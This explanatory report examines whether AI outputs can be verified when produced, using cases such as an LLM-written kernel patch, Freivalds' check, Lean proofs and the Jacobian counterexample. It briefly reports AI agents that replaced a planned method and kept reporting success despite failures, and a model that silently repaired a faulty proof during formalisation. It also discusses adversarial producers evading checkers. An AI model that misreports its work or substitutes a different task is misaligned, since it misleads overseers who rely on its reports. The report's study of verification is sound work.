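# Whether AI outputs can be verified when they are produced or only by the success of their use

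## What it means to verify an output, and when it can be done

Verifying an AI output means finding out whether it is correct. People can try to do this when the output is produced, by running a test, checking a proof or asking a reviewer, or they can wait to see what happens when it is used. The two judgements can disagree, and for some outputs only one is possible. Software engineers and physicians developed much of the vocabulary for this problem before language models existed, and the problem is still easiest to see in program code.

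### One patch, from writing to aftermath

Version 6.15 of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, contains a small patch (a set of changes to existing code) that a large language model wrote in full, including the note describing the change. Sasha Levin, the developer who submitted it, presented it at a conference in June 2025 as an example of what such models do well, as Corbet reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025). The patch moved a lookup table from one programming interface to another. The old code gave the table's size as 128, but the new interface required the exponent, 7, since 2^7 = 128. The model converted the number correctly and also removed an operation that the new interface made unnecessary.

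As soon as the patch was produced, anyone could compile it, run it and compare the new lines with the old. Levin reviewed and tested it, and he knew the new interface well because he had written it. The maintainer who merged the patch also read it. Both missed that the new declaration of the table lacked a performance hint, `__read_mostly`, that the old one had. The maintainer, nevets (2025), explained in *ReviewGPT*, a comment under Corbet's article, that he missed the removal because he thought Levin had written the patch himself and would not have dropped the hint without mentioning it.

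Using the code was unlikely to expose the slip. The hint affects only speed, and the table serves trace output, where the maintainer saw no great need for speed. One reader thought that the kernel's newer guidelines might even favour leaving the hint out. A commenter exposed the slip on the day Corbet's article appeared by reading the old line against the new one, evidence that had been in the patch from the start.

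Testing the patch could not have revealed its later consequences. By August, Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, described a dispute among kernel developers that he said had arguably begun with the first article. They disagreed over whether contributors must disclose LLM-written code, who is responsible for it, and what the project risks if somebody later claims copyright in it. The courts may take years to settle the copyright question.

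### The terms

Here, an *output* is anything an AI system produces for use, such as an answer, a proof, a program, a forecast, a design or a piece of advice. A *specification* states the requirements for an output, and *correctness* means meeting them, whether or not using the output turns out well. The same output can be correct under one specification and incorrect under another. Levin's patch is correct if the task was to make the table work under the new interface, but incorrect if the task was to change the interface and leave everything else alone. The maintainer took the stricter view and wrote that removing the hint should have been a separate patch.

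A *verifier* is any procedure, person or model that accepts or rejects an output. In a *production-time check*, the verifier does this before anyone relies on the output. A *downstream test* judges the output by what happens when somebody uses it. Running a program against a set of tests counts as a production-time check because nobody relies on the program yet.

Checking an output against its specification does not show whether the specification was right. Engineers call the first task verification and the second validation. Course slides from UC Irvine, which take their formal definitions from a 1984 article by B. W. Boehm, summarize the difference as "Am I building the product right?" versus "Am I building the right product?" NASA's engineering guidebook, in the comparison of official definitions by Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), contrasts meeting specifications with assuring that the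 system "accomplishes its purpose". Some sources use the terms differently. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), for example, uses "validation" for checking whether code meets its specification, which this report calls verification.

In an example from *claimcheck* (2026), a developer wants a program that sorts a list. The formal specification requires the output to be in increasing order, and a machine proves that the code satisfies it on every input. But the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returned an empty list would also pass. The proof checker can't detect this omission because it has access only to the specification, not to the developer's request in English.

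Some validation is possible before use. A careful reader of that specification could have caught the omission before anyone ran the program. But the fuller validation that Scukanec and van Gaasbeek describe requires at least a trial of the actual product, because representative operators must run it in a representative environment to see whether it meets the customer's needs.

### Correct outputs and successful ones

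Correctness and success in use are separate properties, so an output can have both, either or neither. Levin's other example, an LLM-written script called git-resolve, has both, as far as anyone has reported. It turns an ambiguous label for a recorded change into the full one, includes its own tests, and is used daily by kernel developers. Levin's patch succeeded in use even though it is incorrect on the strict reading of its task. The sorting program is correct because it satisfies every line of its specification, but it can fail in use because a user who needed the items back may lose them.

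*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an output that was incorrect and also failed in use. In this case study, LLM agents attempted four machine-learning research projects, one of which planned to join a particular learned simulator to a particular tree-search planner. When training ran into time limits with 1% of its steps complete, the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler and more familiar one, and the project failed at the evaluation stage. Across the projects, the agents kept reporting success despite plain failures, so the producer's own account is a poor guide to whether an output is correct or will succeed in use.

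The mixed cases cause most of the trouble. Someone who judged only by use would accept the incorrect patch and reject the correct sorting program. Someone who then concludes that the sorting code is buggy will ask for new code, which can fail in the same way when written to the same specification.

### How far to trust a pass

Verifiers err in two directions: a *false accept* passes an incorrect output, and a *false reject* fails a correct one. Suppose that a share p of a system's outputs is correct, and that the verifier passes a share s of the correct ones and a share f of the incorrect ones. Bayes' theorem then gives

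P(correct given pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The probability that a passing output is correct is the share of all outputs that are correct and pass, divided by the share of all outputs that pass. Suppose a verifier passes 95% of correct outputs (s = 0.95) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.10), and it checks a batch of 2,000. If 30% of the outputs are correct (p = 0.30), then 570 of the 600 correct outputs pass, along with 140 of the 1,400 incorrect ones, so about 80% of the 710 passing outputs are correct. If 5% are correct (p = 0.05), the same verifier passes 95 of the 100 correct outputs and 190 of the 1,900 incorrect ones, so only about 33% of the 285 passing outputs are correct.

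Physicians call this quantity the positive predictive value, and it is easy to confuse with s. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate-cancer test that comes out positive for about 86% of patients who have the disease. The probability that a patient who tests positive has cancer also depends on how common the disease is and how often healthy people test positive, so the 86% figure alone does not make cancer almost certain after a positive result.

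*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the formula in terms of odds: a pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by s/f, which is 9.5 in the example. At p = 0.05, a pass raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33%. Lowering f can increase this probability much more than raising s. Raising s to 1 would increase it only to about 34%, while cutting f to 0.01 would increase it to 83%.

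A second check with the original rates would multiply the odds by 9.5 again only if its errors were independent of the first check's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that asking the same verifier twice about the same output does not meet that condition. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats f as varying from case to case, with the highest values on errors that the producing model tends to make and the verifier tends to miss. In the extreme case, a verifier always catches the same 90% of incorrect outputs and never catches the other 10%, so f remains 0.10 even after a hundred runs.

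An output's length also matters when the verifier checks only part of it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who checks five randomly chosen claims in a report and passes it if all five hold up. Suppose half of all reports are sound and the other half contain two false claims each. If reports have 10 claims, a bad one passes 22% of the time, and a report that passes has an 82% chance of being sound. If they have 80 claims, a bad one passes 88% of the time, and a report that passes has only a 53% chance of being sound, barely above the 50% chance before the check. Keeping that chance at 80% or more for an 80-claim report would take 40 checks. These figures assume that the reviewer never misjudges a claim he checks, and the experiments behind them used claims from fact-checking datasets, so real reviewers of LLM-written reports will probably do worse.

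The quantity that the formula computes has been roughly measured for code. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the code of an open-source project and a description of a problem, and writes a patch. According to Epoch AI, two sets of tests then check the patch: fail-to-pass tests, which should fail before the fix and pass after it, and pass-to-pass tests, which should pass both times. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

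That half already allows for inconsistency in the reviewers' judgments, since they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. Some of the rejections concerned style, so the maintainers were applying a stricter specification than the tests did. The agents also had a single attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result is best read as a warning that a patch can pass the tests and still not be good enough to merge, and METR does not claim that it shows a limit on what the models can do. False rejects seem rarer. METR's reviewers looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* identifies a likely cause, which is that project tests are often written to check one specific change and can be too strict for other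 sound solutions.

### Which tasks are easy to check

The values of s and f that are achievable in practice vary greatly from task to task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gave the name "asymmetry of verification" to the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks take about as much effort to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or writing a data-processing program. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

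The Instagram example is weaker than it looks, because a layperson can see that pages load and photographs appear, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. The quick check covers much less of the specification than the engineers had to meet. The essay and the diet are slow to check for different reasons. Checking the essay takes a lot of work, so more fact-checkers would finish sooner, but no one can know whether the diet works until people have eaten it.

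Wei lists five conditions under which checking is easy enough to train on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, beyond a bare right or wrong

From these he derives verifier's law: the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that most proposed benchmarks were easy to check and that AI systems have since solved them. But Wei observes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. His proposed mechanism, that fast and reliable verdicts let a network learn from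 many more attempts, is plausible even without this evidence, but he doesn't show that ease of training is proportional to verifiability.

If he is even roughly right, the formula gives worse results on hard-to-check tasks for two reasons. The verifier is poor, so f is high, and the models have had less useful training on these tasks, so p is likely to be low.

Wei notes that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key, for example, makes a competition problem trivial to grade. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that can be checked as they stand, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests, from those that can be checked only with privileged information, such as known answers. An answer key helps to train a model and to measure p, but it can't help someone check a new output when nobody knows the answer.

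### Three answers

People can verify an output when it is produced if the specification captures what they want and an adequate check against it is practical. The strongest case is a machine-checkable proof. People can verify other outputs, such as the diet, only downstream, because the facts that would settle the matter do not exist until somebody has used the output. A source's *track record*, the measured frequency with which its past outputs proved correct under stated conditions, can also be evidence that a new output is correct. When the kernel maintainer saw Levin's name on the patch, he relied informally on something like Levin's track record, although a model had written the code.

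## Outputs that come with a proof a machine can check

Suppose an AI system reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both, is 18. A person could check this by working out the answer again, but the system can save them that work by also supplying the numbers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The person then only needs to check the equation and confirm that 18 divides 252 and 198, which it does, 14 and 11 times.

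The numbers 4 and −5 are a *certificate*, extra information that comes with an output and lets a simple procedure confirm that the output is correct. The person running the procedure doesn't need to know how the system found the answer or whether the system is reliable. If the system had reported 9, which also divides 252 and 198, it could not have supplied a valid certificate, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18. The check therefore can't accept a wrong answer from any system, even a dishonest one.

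### Checking a matrix product

Some outputs need no certificate because random tests of the output itself are enough. The standard example is a check that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. A producer receives two matrices (here, square tables of numbers) A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a third matrix, C, as their product. Multiplying A by B again in the usual way takes n^3 multiplications. The check works as follows:

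1. Toss a coin n times to pick a column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives Cr.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ. If they agree, start again with new coin tosses.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n^2 multiplications, so a round takes about 3n^2. For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product.

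For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the producer returns C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). If r = (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8) and A(Br) = (22, 50), but Cr = (22, 51), so the check rejects C. It also rejects C if r = (1, 1). If r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by 0 and C passes the round. C therefore passes for two of the four equally likely choices of r, a chance of exactly 1/2.

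A wrong product of any size passes this check with probability at most one half. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr equals d times the j-th entry of r, plus a sum that depends only on the other entries of r. Whatever those other entries are, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two values makes the total zero, and the coin toss that sets the j-th entry picks that value half the time.

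A wrong product passes 20 rounds, each with fresh coin tosses, with probability at most (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. A correct product always passes, as long as the arithmetic is exact. In Bayes' formula, s is therefore 1 and f is below one in a million. Even if only one product in a thousand were correct to begin with, a product that passed would be correct with probability about 99.9%.

Repeating the check makes a missed error less likely because the randomness comes from the coin and the 1/2 bound holds for every wrong product, although repetition can fail when the same language model reviews the same output twice. The only condition is that the coin is tossed after the producer has committed to C. A producer who knew in advance that r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column without being caught.

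### Programs that supply evidence

A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with every answer. For example, a program might decide whether a group of people can form two teams with no two enemies on the same team. If they can, the program returns the teams. If they can't, it returns a ring of an odd number of people, each an enemy of the next. Teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. Both certificates are easy to check, so the user can reject any wrong answer caused by a bug in the program, though the bug may still leave the user without an answer.

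Some certificates are very long. A solver for logical constraints can show that a solution exists by presenting it, but showing that none exists may take an enormous proof. When Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used such a solver in 2016 to settle a problem about colouring whole numbers, the proof took up about 200 terabytes. A machine could still check it step by step, though it was far too long for a person to read.

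Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed another approach in the late 1980s. Their *program checker* tests a program's answer to one input by running the same program on other inputs and comparing the results. One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Suppose it answers "different". The checker secretly picks one of the two networks by coin toss, shuffles its labels and runs the program to see whether the shuffled network matches the first. If the two networks are different, a correct program's answer will always agree with the coin toss. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either one, so the program's answer will agree with the coin toss only half the time. As with Freivalds' check, repeating the test makes it very unlikely that a wrong answer is accepted. The checker doesn't establish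 that the program is correct on any other input.

*Interactive proofs*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, extend this kind of questioning to any producer, however powerful or dishonest. A verifier with limited computing power asks random questions and checks that the producer's replies are consistent. Adi Shamir later proved that these exchanges can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. In 2024, Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum applied the idea to machine learning by training models to convince a fixed verifier. In their experiments, a small language model computed greatest common divisors and supplied numbers like the 4 and −5 above. Better training increases the share of correct answers that the model can prove, but it has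 no effect on false accepts, because the verifier provides the guarantee against them. This guarantee applies to each answer that passes, unlike a benchmark score, which describes a model's average performance.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

These methods each cover particular kinds of problem. A *proof assistant*, such as the widely used Lean or Isabelle, is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and it covers anything they can state and prove in that language. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems divide the work. A person or a language model writes a formal statement and then issues commands, called *tactics*, that break the goal into smaller ones. The tactics build a *proof object*, a complete record of the argument. A small program called the *kernel* checks this object and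 accepts or rejects the proof.

In Lean, a proof object is an expression much like one in a programming language. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If h is such a function and p is a proof of P, then `h p`, which applies h to p, is a proof of Q. The kernel confirms this by checking that h takes a proof of P and that p is one. A long proof contains many such steps, and the kernel checks them all.

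Nobody has to trust the tactics, or a language model that picks them, because the checker rejects any bad expression a faulty tactic builds. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool, for example, sends a problem to outside provers and then tries to rebuild inside Isabelle any proof they return. Jiang and colleagues also mention GPT-f, an early system that combined a language model with proof search in the formal language Metamath. Its developers reported that 23 of its proofs were accepted into Metamath's main library, each shorter than the existing proof of the same theorem.

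Some things still require trust:

- **The logic and axioms.** If these contradict each other, the kernel can accept a proof of anything. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and the list also reveals whether the author left a gap with the placeholder `sorry`.
- **The kernel, the compiler and the hardware.** A bug in any of them could let a bad proof through. Running the proof object through a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk.
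- **The definitions and the statement.** A theorem about prime numbers is only as good as the library's definition of "prime", and a valid proof of the wrong statement still passes.

Jiang and colleagues point out that proof checking remains possible despite Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The theorems imply that any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that covers basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. But any proof that exists is finite, so the kernel can check it step by step.

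Writing the proof takes the most work. Jiang and colleagues note that formal proofs of the Four Colour Theorem and the Kepler conjecture required a great deal of expert work on statements, libraries and upkeep. Language models can do part of that work without the reader having to trust them.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

An AI-assisted result from July 2026 on the Jacobian conjecture is close to an ideal case for checking an output when it is produced. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the conjecture in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to take a point with n complex coordinates to another such point. The *Jacobian determinant* of a map is a quantity calculated from its derivatives. If it isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible in a small region around that point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another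 polynomial map reverses the whole map.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false. He credited Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with asking about it, and credited "fable", Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, with working on it during the World Cup final. The post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces in part, gives this map in three dimensions:

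F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)^2 z + 3xy^2 (4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x^2 y − x^3 z )

Sources date the post to 19 or 20 July, probably because of time zones. Human Progress repeats a news report's description of a "216-character counterexample". Yates writes in *Presenter's Friend* that 216 characters is the length of the post after its opening sentence. The three formulas take up fewer than 100 characters.

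A checker has two things to confirm. The first is that F sends different points to the same place. At (0, 0, −1/4), the formulas give (−1/4, 0, 0) almost immediately. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The three formulas then give:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points, so no inverse exists.

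The second is that the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The checker differentiates each of the three formulas with respect to x, y and z, and puts the results in a 3 × 3 matrix. Where x = 0, the rows are (3yz + 7y^3, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y^2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2. For other values of x the expressions are longer, but the other terms cancel and the determinant is still −2. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) calls this a tedious but simple calculus exercise.

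A reader could avoid the algebra by testing the determinant at random points, much as in Freivalds' check. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the determinant of a map of this degree could be a polynomial of degree up to 18. If the determinant were not always −2, the chance of it equaling −2 at a point with coordinates drawn at random from 18 million whole numbers would be at most 18 in 18 million, or one in a million.

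The proof assistant Isabelle has also checked the result. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, entered the map in Isabelle as symbolic expressions. They proved that their rules for differentiating such expressions agree with the ordinary derivative, that the determinant is −2 at every point, and that three distinct points have the same image. They also defined a polynomial inverse and proved that this map has none. They extended the result to every dimension above three by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. AI helped write the proof, but that is no reason to doubt it, because Isabelle checked the final version.

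Finding the map was much harder than checking it. By Tao's formula, a determinant of degree 18 could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. A general map with three components of degree seven in three variables has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each component. A brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to succeed, but a counterexample would be easy to recognise. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* quotes a 2017 forum comment that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down a formula that disproved the conjecture.

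The check does not show why the map works. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that people could confirm that the result was correct, but he also wanted "to be able to tell a story" about it. Mathematicians had explanations within days. In Tao's version, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which usually has three linear factors. Any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, builds on David Speyer's geometric explanation, which uses the tangent lines of a curve, to construct further counterexamples in higher dimensions. These explanations help mathematicians find new results, but they were not needed to verify the first one.

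Few mathematical outputs are this easy to check. Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* contrasts the post with an OpenAI model's disproof of another conjecture in May 2026. That disproof ran to about 125 pages, and nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper to explain it. Human checks of work on the Jacobian conjecture have failed before. In 2004, one expert announced that he had spent about a hundred hours checking a proof of the two-dimensional case and that it was correct, but that case is still open.

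### Whether checking is easier than producing

Checking is easier than producing in the Jacobian example, but John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it is a mistake to assume this holds in general. He attributes the intuition to thinking about NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proven, that many of these solutions are hard to find. Even if they are right, this only shows that checking is easier than producing among problems whose solutions are easy to check.

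His counterexample is programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. He also thought that the halting example relied on awkward cases. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches tall, he needs precise instruments to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he receives does, he can reject it.

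Wentworth answered that the real difficulty arises when the producer may be an adversary looking for outputs that will fool the checker, because the checker then has to handle every possible input. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

Christiano accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. An attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw, while a defender has to search everywhere. But a flaw is usually easy to confirm once found, so one AI system could look for flaws in another's work and a person could check each reported flaw. He also thought that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad output. Another participant in the discussion pointed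 out that confirming and fixing reported flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left.

Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about the evidence. Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to recognise after somebody has pointed it out. He had looked at entries from a contest for writing malicious code that looks innocent, and found them fairly easy to recognise once explained. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that researchers could look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and could settle disputes about software by having somebody carry out the attack.

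Wentworth is right that checking is not easier than producing in general, and this matters in practice when there is an adversary. But Christiano points out that the person checking can send an output back. If he accepts only outputs he can confirm, he never has to judge the hard cases, but he will reject some correct outputs. This works well if the producer can usually supply another output that is easier to confirm, but not if the only good outputs are hard to confirm. Wentworth and Christiano do not settle how often each situation arises in the work people want to give to AI systems.

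A certificate can make an output easier to check. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but someone who sees only the product may find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer, who already knows the factors, includes them as a certificate, the checker needs only one multiplication and two primality tests, for which fast methods exist.

### What no general procedure can decide

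Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem in general. Suppose a program H could correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs that it does not. So H is wrong about D, and no such H can exist.

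Rice's theorem extends this to almost everything people want to know about what a program does. If some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, such as sorting all lists correctly, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem concerns what a program computes, so it does not apply to features of the program's text, such as whether it contains a loop.

Both results are about procedures that must work on every program, but many particular programs can still be verified. A program with no loops or recursion, built only from basic operations that always finish, will halt. Many programs with loops are also easy to verify, for example when a counter goes down by one on each pass and the loop ends at zero. Mathematical proof is similar. Jiang and colleagues note that, for the standard logic known as first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually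 find a proof of any valid statement but may run forever on an invalid one. Checking a given proof, however, always finishes.

A person can reasonably ask an AI system for a program together with a proof that the program halts, or that it sorts every list. The system can choose to write a program whose behaviour it can prove, and a proof checker's kernel can check the proof even if the system is an adversary. The undecidability results would matter if the person had to judge every program correctly without being given a proof.

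This policy excludes some programs that may be good. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. It has halted on every number tried, but mathematicians have not proved that it always will (the Collatz problem). Someone who insists on a proof has to reject it for now. The producer could add a limit of a million steps so that the program obviously halts, but it might then stop before reaching 1.

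## Whether the check tests what was asked

A proof checker's kernel can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people rarely ask their questions in a formal language, so a person or, increasingly, a language model has to translate the question first. If the translation changes the meaning, the kernel may accept a valid proof that doesn't answer the question. A program can also pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, and a benchmark can mark a correct answer wrong because its answer key contains a mistake. These are all cases of a *specification gap*, a difference between what somebody asked or claimed and what the check tests.

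### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, locate the gap by dividing every check into three parts. The *claim* is what an author states in words, formulas or tables. The *artefact* is what a tool actually runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation model. The *verdict* is the result the tool returns, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A well-tested tool gives good reason to trust the step from artefact to verdict, but no information about the step from claim to artefact, because that step was finished before the tool ran.

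Suppose a paper claims that a drug helped the patients in a trial, and an AI system writes the script that tests this claim. If the script leaves out the patients who quit early, the statistics package will still compute the right p-value for the data it received. Running the script in a second package would give the same number, so it would not reveal the problem.

Eigner and colleagues distinguish two ways an artefact can be faithful to a claim. It is *statement-faithful* if it establishes the same conclusion about the same objects, under the same assumptions and with the same numbers. It is *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning. A reader who wants to know only whether a theorem is true needs the first kind, but checking whether a particular written proof is correct requires both.

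Most of the evidence in their paper comes from other people's work. They add a demonstration on two short claims, which they say is not an evaluation. One claim was that the maximum of xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. Their system tested both readings using Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics. Each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, but no tool could determine which reading the author meant.

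The other claim was that 6 divides n^3 − n for every natural number n. MATLAB, a package for numerical and symbolic computation, could not prove this directly. The AI system therefore wrote code that checked six cases, one for each remainder n can leave when divided by 6, and every case passed. But the reason six cases cover every n appeared only in a code comment, and MATLAB doesn't check comments. The reason is sound, so the claim is true, but MATLAB had verified less than a reader would assume from the word "confirmed".

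### The Navier–Stokes proof and its formal version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a flow can break down in this way if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. The company published a written proof and a Lean formalisation. An internal system found the proof in about 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalising and verifying it.

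Mathematicians found the 166-page paper very hard to read, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But because the Lean code compiled, few thought the paper was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the community seemed to agree on this basis that the proof was correct.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match. Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a known smooth periodic function of two variables, N is the derivative in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The lemma limits the size of φ and its first m derivatives in terms of the size of F and its derivatives. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the code uses m + 5.

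The difference comes from how each argument adds up waves. F is a sum of waves with different frequencies k, and if r of its derivatives are bounded, the wave at frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|^r. Solving the equation can multiply that size by about |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by another |k|^m, so the result has size at most about |k|^(m + 1 − r). In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if this exponent is below −2. With r = m + 4 the exponent is −3, which is low enough. The Lean proof goes through a more general result that uses one more derivative, so its exponent is −4. It assumes more about F to reach the same conclusion, so it doesn't establish the lemma as the paper states it.

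The other main example is a limit on the effect of pressure, inequality 10.19, which the paper uses to show that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. Let B measure the size of the difference between the two flows, A how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and R the size of the region. C is a constant that doesn't depend on R. The two limits are:

- in the paper, (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
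- in the Lean code, C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R^2) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree once the paper's factor of 1/R is multiplied in, but the rest differs, and A appears only in the Lean version. The paper shows only that B can't be too large compared with A, and removing A from the Lean limit would require the opposite inequality. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the transform and needs an extra derivative, which is where A comes from.

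Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages and said they suspected a mistranslation. Such a leading question could easily produce a false alarm, but here anyone can compare m + 4 in the paper with m + 5 in the code. Finding such differences is much harder than confirming them. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking.

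### How a mismatch arises

Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how AI systems usually write formal proofs. The system receives a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof, drafts Lean code, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the formal statement. It doesn't compare the code with the written proof, so the system can pass the check by repairing a mistake in that proof or finding another argument.

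They demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x^3 − x^2 − x + 1, which is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)^2, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)^2(x + 1). A reader who saw only the faulty proof and the message that Lean had accepted its "translation" would conclude that the original proof was correct.

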